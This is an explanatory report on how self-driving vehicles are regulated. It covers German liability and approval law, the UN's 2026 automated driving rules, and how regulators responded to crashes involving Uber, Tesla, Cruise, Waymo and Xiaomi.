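German law already made a vehicle's keeper liable for injury and damage regardless of fault, and the new laws kept that rule. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) explains that only force majeure excuses the keeper, and that a fault in the automation does not normally count. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, the law doubled the ceiling on compensation for injuries to €10 million.

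In a Level 3 car, the driver can be liable as well. The law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, for example by showing that the system was in control and had given no warning. A Level 4 vehicle has no driver. Its technical supervisor is liable only for negligently or deliberately breaching a duty, and the law does not presume fault. The keeper must also insure the supervisor.

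The federal government's bill also made keepers strictly liable for slow vehicles that were driving themselves. Keepers are normally exempt from strict liability if their vehicle cannot exceed 20 km/h. Many driverless shuttles are slow, so without this change a pedestrian hit by one might have had neither a driver nor a keeper to hold responsible.

The German rules protect victims better than they settle whether the insurer or the manufacturer finally pays. Manufacturers are liable for defective products under separate law. In practice, the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, but often fails because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. A new EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically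 complex cases.

### Legal necessity, industrial policy and accidents

The simplest explanation for Germany's early start is that driverless operation would have been unlawful without a statute. EU approval law assumed that every vehicle had a driver, including in its rules on the driver's seat and field of view. Companies could already run trials with exemptions from the states concerned, but they needed a person ready to intervene. Under type approval, guidance could not have lifted that requirement, so companies needed a binding law before they could offer a driverless service.

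The government needed an inventive legal argument to legislate on its own. It said that a driverless shuttle was legally closer to a robot than to a motor vehicle as the EU understood the term, so national law could cover it. A month later, it wrote in its evaluation of the 2017 act that EU rules did not allow it to set technical requirements for ordinary cars.

Legal necessity explains why Germany used a statute, but not why it acted when it did. Other EU countries worked under the same approval law, but the research service names only Germany and France as early movers on Level 4. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018) compared national policies and found that most governments were still avoiding strict measures, though Germany and Britain had already legislated on liability. Germany could also have waited for the EU, which adopted its own approval rules for driverless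 systems in August 2022.

In the 2021 bill, the government wrote "None" under the heading "Alternatives", explaining that there were no international rules and that further delay would endanger Germany's leading position in automated driving. It repeated this almost word for word in its reasons for the ordinance, printed by the Bundesrat (2022), the chamber that represents the states. The government already had this industrial aim in 2015, when it adopted a strategy whose title included the goals of keeping Germany the leading supplier of the technology and making it the leading market.

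Governments write the official reasons for a bill to win support for it, so the German government may have exaggerated the race with other countries. Still, industrial policy explains the timing better than the legal gap does. Legal certainty is harder to separate from industrial policy, because certainty about liability and approval was part of what the industry needed to invest. Legal certainty was probably the stronger motive in 2017, when the main question was whether drivers would be blamed for using a product as its maker intended.

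The German government saw its 2021 act chiefly as a way to bring a safer technology into use. In its official reasons for the act, it argued that human error causes the great majority of German crashes and that driverless vehicles, which react faster, could prevent some of them. It did not cite any crash involving an automated vehicle. Its evaluation of the 2017 act mentions incidents in American pilot projects, but only in a survey of what other countries were doing. American regulators, by contrast, have more often tightened their rules to deal with risks from vehicles already on the road.

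### What the evaluations found

Parliament passed both laws before there was much practical experience to draw on, so it required the transport ministry to review them. The April 2021 report on the 2017 act had almost no evidence from Germany to evaluate, because nobody had registered a car with a Level 3 system there and the government knew of no application for approval. The government suggested that manufacturers had been waiting for the UN regulation and needed time to finish developing the technology. Drivers' ability to look away safely and then take over again was still untested in everyday German traffic.

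The 2021 act required the ministry to evaluate the law's effects on the development of autonomous driving, its compatibility with data protection and the lessons from test permits after the end of 2023. The government foresaw that there might again be too little evidence, so the clause allows for a second evaluation by 2030. When the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reviewed the remaining legal obstacles in May 2026, they drew on three outside studies and the views of industry, but not on a ministry evaluation.

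### Approvals, deployments and reform

On 27 April 2026, nearly five years after the act, the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4. Since 2022 manufacturers have had a second route, an EU small-series type approval, which allows up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Level 4 vehicles were running only in trials, many of them in public transport. In Berlin, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA and the city's transport company BVG have been testing autonomous shuttles since October 2025 (Drechsel and Sayman, 2026). Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz planned to launch robotaxis for business customers during 2026.

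The KBA had approved two Level 3 systems, one from Mercedes-Benz and one from BMW. Each cost the buyer about €6,000 extra. The Mercedes system could drive at up to 95 km/h on the motorway behind another vehicle, and BMW's at up to 60 km/h. Nobody has published figures for how many customers bought them. In early 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping the feature from their new models and returning to Level 2 assistance, reportedly because demand was too low to justify the cost.

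Officials nevertheless expect driverless services soon. Hauslbauer (2026), a transport researcher at the German Aerospace Center, described regular operation as imminent and quoted the governing coalition's promise to create the conditions for it. An ordinance from July 2025 already lets a person drive a vehicle by remote control.

A more modest reform, a government bill before the Bundestag in early 2026, would bring the legal terms for Level 3 into line with international usage. Richard Damm, the KBA's president, supported it at a hearing in February but said that wider use would require further changes. In his written evidence, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026), he asked for simpler approval of vehicles and operating areas, and for changes to rules on driving and rest times that make little sense without a driver. Bitkom,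 the digital industry's association, asks for harmonised approvals, an end to duplicate checks and a workable way to use Level 4 functions in private cars in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026).

The main obstacle cited in the studies and by the companies that the research service surveyed is the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, which Germany cannot fix alone. Without common rules and standards, manufacturers cannot sell enough vehicles outside Germany to make production profitable.

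## How did the United Nations turn guidelines into regulations?

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first harmonised rules for automated driving systems in general, the kind of rules companies in Germany had been asking for. Governments and carmakers had worked towards them for about a decade, and most of the documents they produced in that time were not binding.

### Two forums and two vehicle treaties

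Two bodies under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) share responsibility for driverless cars. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) oversees the traffic conventions, which cover drivers and their conduct. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes the technical rules for building vehicles. A driverless car could meet every technical rule and still be illegal to use where traffic law requires a driver.

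WP.29 works under two treaties. One of them, the 1958 Agreement, requires countries that apply a UN Regulation to accept each other's type approvals under it. For example, if the Dutch authority approves a headlamp under a Regulation that Japan also applies, Japan cannot require a second approval. A new Regulation needs the support of four-fifths of the parties present and voting. The parties then have six months to object, and the Regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do. A party that does not object is bound once the Regulation is in force, unless it has given notice that it will not apply it.

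The United States, Canada and China have not joined the 1958 Agreement, but they work with the other countries under the 1998 Agreement, which produces "global technical regulations". These contain technical requirements but no system of mutual approval, so countries that rely on self-certification can use them too. The parties adopt them by consensus, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains. One vote against blocks a text, but an abstention does not.

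Under Article 7 of the 1998 Agreement, a party that votes for a global technical regulation must put it through its own rulemaking process and seek a prompt decision. The party does not have to adopt the regulation, but if it decides against adoption, it must notify the UN and explain why. If it has not decided within a year, it must report on its progress. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the duty more loosely, saying each party "is expected to initiate processes to incorporate parts or all" of the text. Years can pass before a party proposes a rule. The United States voted in 2008 for a global regulation on protecting pedestrians in collisions, and NHTSA did not propose a matching standard until 2024.

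### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The United States is a party only to an older convention, from 1949.

Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy proposed the first change, which took effect on 23 March 2016. A system that influences how the vehicle drives is now compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the UN's vehicle rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment allowed systems that steer and brake by themselves but continued to require a driver. Germany was still working within this limit in 2021, when it required a technical supervisor for each driverless vehicle.

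WP.1 next addressed driverless vehicles. In September 2018 it adopted a non-binding resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles. The resolution recommends that an automated driving system should put road safety first, obey traffic rules, tolerate other people's mistakes and operate only in the conditions it was designed for. The system should also bring the vehicle to a safe state if it cannot finish a journey. Governments disagreed at the time about whether the conventions already allowed driverless vehicles, but a resolution let them agree on how such vehicles should behave without settling that question.

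A second amendment to the Vienna Convention took effect on 14 July 2022. Under the new Article 34 *bis*, a vehicle satisfies the requirement for a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles may operate. This applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a driverless lorry that is legal in one country does not gain the right to enter another.

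The 2018 recommendations did not become treaty duties. The amendment to the traffic treaty mainly removed an obstacle to national rules, leaving each country to decide what to require of the vehicles, while the UN's vehicle forum turned guidelines into obligations.

### One narrow rule, and guidelines for the rest

In June 2019 WP.29 adopted a framework document on automated vehicles, which China, the European Union, Japan and the United States had proposed. Its aim was that automated vehicles should not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths or injuries. It listed subjects that needed work, including safe responses to failure, object detection, validation, cybersecurity and data recording. The list overlaps heavily with NHTSA's 2017 guidance, but WP.29 assigned the subjects to expert groups with deadlines instead of leaving companies to address them on their own. The cybersecurity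 company AUTOCRYPT reports in *The UN GTR for ADS* that one group worked on what an automated driving system must be able to do and another on how to validate it.

WP.29 adopted its first binding rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in June 2020 without waiting for those groups. The Regulation took effect in January 2021. It allowed a passenger car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h, in a single lane, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds, then slow down and stop. It must also record when the system was driving.

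Some of these requirements are very specific. At 60 km/h, for instance, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or just under 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. The drafters could be this precise because they had excluded most of what makes driving hard. A car following others in one lane of a motorway in slow traffic faces fairly few dangers, such as another vehicle cutting in, and engineers can test how the car handles each one.

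WP.29 then extended the Regulation to lorries and buses in 2021. In June 2022 it raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, with effect from January 2023. Without the higher limit, Mercedes-Benz could not have offered its 95 km/h system in Germany.

No comparable list of dangers exists for a vehicle that drives itself through a city. WP.29 therefore started with guidelines, publishing a set on testing in 2022 and a combined set on safety requirements and testing in 2024. Their main idea is that no single kind of test is enough. A simulation can run through thousands of rare situations cheaply, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the world. A test track gives real and repeatable results, but only for a few situations. Driving on public roads is realistic, but testers cannot make specific events happen on demand, such as a child running out from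 behind a bus. The guidelines recommended using all three, auditing the manufacturer's safety processes, and collecting reports from vehicles in service to find out what the tests had missed.

The guidelines were not binding on manufacturers or governments. But the 2024 document was meant "to inform regulatory development", according to its title, and WP.29 had already set up a new working group to write the regulations. The UN used the guidelines as a first draft of the regulations and had set a date for the final version.

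### What became mandatory in June 2026

The working group wrote a UN Regulation for the 1958 Agreement and a global technical regulation for the 1998 Agreement. The two texts share the same technical requirements and cover systems at Level 3 and above. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs such a person must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if nobody responds.

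The table compares the earlier guidelines with the adopted rules, using summaries from UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and the document service GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

| Subject | Guidelines of 2022 and 2024 | Rules of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Authorities should audit how the manufacturer manages safety | The manufacturer must have an audited system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system |
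| Safety case | The manufacturer should set out its safety claims, arguments and evidence | The manufacturer must document a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely |
| Testing | Manufacturers should combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and check that the simulation is credible | Manufacturers must use all three, and their test environments must meet credibility criteria |
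| Monitoring in service | Manufacturers should collect and report evidence from vehicles on the road | Manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report on it |

Vehicles must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events, as Regulation 157 already required for automated lane keeping.

The rules cover almost the same subjects as the guidelines, but the consequences of ignoring them are different. A manufacturer that neglected the guidelines risked nothing under UN law, while one without a safety management system will be unable to get approval under the new Regulation.

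The duties are still much less specific than those for lane keeping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, speaking for the working group in March 2026, said that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley likewise noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft did not prescribe "a single, bright-line performance metric". WP.29 could thus make the rules binding before anyone had agreed on how to measure safe driving in general. The drawback is that a great deal depends on the official who reads the safety case.

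Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because one authority's judgement then counts in many countries. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. The British representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country that applies the Regulation will therefore have to trust foreign officials' assessments on questions that leave plenty of room for judgement.

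WP.29 is trying to narrow the room for interpretation with more guidance. Its working party on automated vehicles has drafted a document that explains the terms, gives examples of good evidence, and defines thresholds for the incidents manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the draft is meant to help authorities apply the rules "without introducing new obligations". GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) says WP.29 was due to consider the draft in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. Some countries wanted it sooner, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their own consultations. Authorities could therefore grant the first approvals before the guidance is adopted.

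Drafting a binding text also required the experts to debate individual terms. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the term "other road user" include animals. Other experts pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours in the same detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question to a later meeting and sent the text forward for the vote.

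### Who voted, and when the rules take effect

Twelve parties voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That same day, the text entered the 1998 Agreement's Global Registry as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

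The committee of the 1958 Agreement adopted the parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, at the same session. The United States had no vote on it. The committee also adopted 92 amendments to fit existing rules to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments matter because many older Regulations assume that a vehicle has a driver and manual controls.

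Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the parties on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a November status report gives 28 January 2027 as the likely date for it to take effect. UN News had said in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the objection period makes that impossible for Regulation 185.

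Countries that were in open conflict over trade and security voted in favour. One reason they agreed is that carmakers wanted the rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that fragmented national approaches had worried manufacturers, and their international association, OICA, welcomed both texts. The European Commission recommended a vote in favour partly because the rules would help European carmakers compete. Crashes played little visible part in the official justifications. Like the German government in 2021, WP.29's members presented binding rules chiefly as a way to bring the technology to market safely.

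Another reason is that the big car-producing powers had written the text themselves. Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States co-chaired the working group. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China led the drafting of the core contents and supplied test data and dozens of proposals. Xinhua is a state news agency, and with six co-chairs any claim to sole leadership is doubtful. But the data may well have been useful, because Chinese companies have run automated vehicles on a scale that few others can match.

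### What still needs national action

Approval of a vehicle does not give anyone the right to operate it. Article 34 *bis* leaves that to national law, so each country must still decide where driverless vehicles may go, who supervises them and who pays for the damage they cause. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators to keep liability clear and not to shift responsibility to the user while the system is driving.

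The European Union has the shortest route. According to the Commission, once a UN Regulation is in force, the EU completes its part by publishing the text in its Official Journal. EU law can then treat the Regulation as a requirement for type approval or as an alternative to the EU's own rules. Australia is a party to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, and its representative welcomed that the drafts took account of this.

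China is writing mandatory national standards that build on the global regulation. Xinhua reports that they will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and stricter duties to train and inform users to prevent misuse. Companies that hoped for one set of rules may therefore have to meet additional ones in the world's largest car market.

The United States will find the text harder to adopt, because NHTSA's planned performance standard must rest on objective tests, while the UN rules rely on a safety case that somebody has to judge. When NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, it specifically asked about conflicts with existing federal standards. The agency could meet its treaty duty by proposing only parts of the text, or by explaining why it cannot adopt any of it. Four weeks after the vote, the Transportation Secretary asked Congress to make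 safety management systems mandatory, which may mean that the department doubts it can impose that part of the UN rules on its own authority.

The vote in Geneva therefore changed nothing for a company operating robotaxis in Texas or California, but it committed the United States to consider, through a public process, duties that federal policy had left voluntary since 2016.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 has extended the working group's mandate by three years and plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. The FIA wants those amendments to be based on evidence from vehicles on the road, which it calls the "true test" of these systems. The reporting duty should supply some of that evidence if enough countries apply the rules and enough manufacturers seek approval under them before the drafts are due.

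## Which incidents changed the rules, and which did not?

Crashes had little visible influence on the German laws or the UN regulations. After incidents in the United States, regulators have often acted against individual companies but have seldom written rules for the whole industry. This pattern is visible in the first binding response to each incident, meaning the first order, suspension or duty that a company could not lawfully ignore.

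### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

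The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Switching it off broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have it. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement from companies testing without anyone in the vehicle, but Uber had an operator on board, so it did not have to file one.

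Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor directed the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. The suspension applied only to Uber. In November 2019, the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no process to review applications.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California. NHTSA declined in March 2020, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information from a safety perspective, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). The lack of agreement was a reasonable objection to grading the assessments but a weak one to collecting them. A year later, NHTSA began collecting crash reports under the Standing General Order, even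 though it had no standard for safe driving to judge them against.

In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB does not mark either recommendation to NHTSA as closed. It also notes that no federal rule requires companies to manage safety risks when they test automated vehicles on public roads.

After the crash, Uber's practices changed more than the rules did. Uber published a self-assessment in November 2018, returned to the road a month later with two people in each car, and began building a safety management system. It also re-ran the crash in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

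### Tesla's Autopilot

Concern about Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, grew over a series of crashes. After a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers monitor drivers' attention more effectively and prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. In 2020, after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects and to write a performance standard for driver monitoring.

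NHTSA opened an evaluation of Autopilot in August 2021. Autoevolution's *What Is Behind the Massive Tesla FSD Recall* reports that the agency had by then identified 11 crashes involving emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot, which had injured 17 people and killed one. NHTSA turned the evaluation into a fuller engineering analysis in June 2022 and eventually examined 956 crashes, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

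In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally disengaged the steering function. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

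No federal standard covered any of this, so NHTSA relied on its power over defects. It argued that Autopilot created a safety problem by giving drivers confidence while doing too little to keep them watching the road. It did not argue that the software had malfunctioned. On 12 December 2023, after several conversations with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles to strengthen the warnings to drivers.

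That was 28 months after the evaluation began and more than seven years after the Williston crash. NHTSA told autoevolution that the investigation's first effect was an earlier recall, of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software in February 2023.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a query into whether the December remedy worked. Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the cars by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That is almost 99%, a rate that recalls requiring a garage visit seldom reach, but it does not measure whether drivers now pay attention. The recall did not cover similar systems from other manufacturers, and the driver-monitoring standard that the NTSB requested in 2020 does not exist.

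### Cruise and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, at up to 11 km/h.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the day after the crash. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video shown to the department ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had then moved again. The department learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately.

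The department needed no new powers to suspend Cruise's permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of the department's existing regulations, including one on unsafe vehicles and one on misrepresenting safety information. Because the department relied on both the car's behaviour and the company's silence, nobody can say whether the dragging alone would have led to the suspension.

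Federal officials had better access to the facts, but Cruise gave them a misleading written account. Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA the video on 3 October, but technical difficulties stopped the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. They gave the agency a copy the same day. But the crash report that Cruise filed that afternoon left out the dragging, as did its ten-day update. NHTSA's *Consent Order* shows that Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November.

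The penalties took longer. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had offered $75,000, and the commission had asked it to justify that figure. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September. In November Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million.

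The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report every 90 days on the miles its cars drove in each postal district, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge safety. NHTSA had imposed no such general duty on Cruise's competitors.

California did pass a general rule, Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in September 2024. It includes requirements for how driverless-car companies communicate with emergency crews. A press release distributed by Publicnow (2024) called the bill "a direct response" to problems in San Francisco, including the dragging and incidents in which cars obstructed firefighters and drove into crime scenes. The main duties took effect in July 2026, almost three years after the Cruise crash.

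### Driverless cars and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, told the agency it had documented 19 illegal passes there.

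Waymo updated its software on 17 November, and the district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, 54 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported the company's statement that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

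A later case involved a remote assistant's mistake, which an update to the driving software alone might not correct. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and this supports Waymo's comparison to some extent.

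On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The query does not establish that the recall failed, and the number of incidents would need to be compared with the number of buses the cars met, which grows as the fleet drives more. Still, almost a year after a quick recall, the matter was not settled.

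### Blocked ambulances and the emergency response bill

NHTSA's letter to developers on 8 July 2026 concerned many separate incidents in which driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. After a fatal shooting at a bar in Austin, for example, a police officer had to drive away a robotaxi that had stopped in front of an ambulance, according to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. The letter named no company, but according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the target was plainly Waymo, which had driverless services in 11 cities.

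In the letter, NHTSA (2026) called the failure a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare cases that developers could leave for later. It summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. It also warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns, but it did not order any company to take specific action.

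Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act later in July. His office's summary, *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, presents the bill as a response to incidents in cities including Austin, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas and San Francisco, and cites NHTSA's letter.

The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would require a company to give emergency services a guide to its vehicles before operating in their area. The guide would explain how to move a vehicle, switch it off, reach the people inside and recover its video. Companies would have to open an emergency hotline within 90 days of enactment. After 180 days, public agencies could use "geofence notices" to tell companies to keep their vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, and renew them while the danger lasted.

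The bill would allow two years for writing the minimum standard and give companies another year to comply. The Transportation Secretary could give vehicles already on the road one more year, so some might not have to meet the standard until four years after enactment. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

California was considering another measure, Senate Bill 1246, which would set emergency response standards for remote operators and local technicians. The bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) said that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to help when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road. Conklin lobbies for the cities that supported the bill.

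### The Xiaomi crash in China

On 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. By Xiaomi's account, the car was using Level 2 driver assistance at 116 km/h when it approached roadworks that had closed its lane. It detected the obstacle and warned the driver, who took over, but the car struck the barrier seconds later. Like crashes involving Autopilot, this one raised the question of how much time and attention a supervising driver has.

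On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in the main carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating its abilities. The ministry was applying a notice on connected vehicles that it had issued with the market regulator in February, a month before the crash.

In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance that included requirements for monitoring drivers. That month the market regulator also announced a recall of about 117,000 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not recognise or respond adequately to some unusual situations. China had proposed a general standard for Level 2 systems within six months of the crash, whereas NHTSA's planned standard leaves those systems out.

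### How long the responses took

| Case | Date | Harm | First binding response | Lag | New general rule or existing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Arizona suspends Uber's testing | 8 days | Existing power, one company |
| Tesla Autopilot | Evaluation opened 13 August 2021 | 11 crashes at first, with one death; at least 13 fatal crashes identified later | Autopilot recall, December 2023 | 28 months from the evaluation | Existing power, one company |
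| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | One pedestrian run over and dragged | California suspends driverless permits | 22 days | Existing power, one company; a state law followed in 2024 |
| Xiaomi | 29 March 2025 | Three people killed | Ministry instructs carmakers to follow its February notice | 18 days | Existing power, whole industry; draft general standard in September 2025 |
| School buses | Video broadcast September 2025 | Illegal passes, no collisions | Waymo recall, December 2025 | About three months; 54 days from the investigation | Existing power, one company |
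| Emergency responders | NHTSA letter of 8 July 2026 | Obstructed ambulances and fire crews | No new federal rule by early December 2026 | Open | Bill for a new general rule |

Every binding first response in the table used a power the government already had. The lag depends more on the kind of power than on the severity of the harm. A state can suspend a company's testing within days if it thinks the public is at risk. A recall usually takes longer because someone must first identify a defect, and the Autopilot investigation had to show a pattern across hundreds of crashes in which the driver was also at fault. Waymo's recall came much sooner than Tesla's, even though Waymo's cars had hit nobody at a school bus.

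### Focusing events

Political scientists call an incident that pushes a problem to the front of public debate a "focusing event". John Kingdon introduced the term in the 1980s, and *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines it more strictly. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem and helps advocates of change mobilise, but Birkland does not claim that it always produces a law.

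Tempe and the Xiaomi crash fit this definition well, and the authorities acted within three weeks of each. The Autopilot crashes and the incidents with emergency crews accumulated over years. The binding response to the Autopilot crashes was slow, and there is still none at federal level to the incidents with emergency crews. Birkland's theory would predict roughly this pattern. But the sudden events also fell under authorities that could act quickly, so the table cannot separate the effect of the shock from the effect of the authorities' power to act.

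Cruise fits less well, because the public and the regulator did not learn the important fact that day. The car's cameras had recorded it, but Cruise controlled the recording. Any autonomous system whose operator holds most of the evidence can present a similar problem. The school-bus incidents came to light partly because other people had cameras. A television station obtained the video from Atlanta, and the bus in the January case carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms.

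A high-profile incident can also prevent legislation. The Tempe crash made the AV START Act harder to defend and so may have delayed a binding federal duty, though the bill might have failed anyway.

Six cases are too few to test a theory, and all six attracted attention. A fair test would include incidents that did comparable harm but hardly anyone noticed.

### Were the rules coming anyway?

Incidents may only speed up rules that officials have already drafted. For example, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, but it had been arguing over similar bills since the 1970s.

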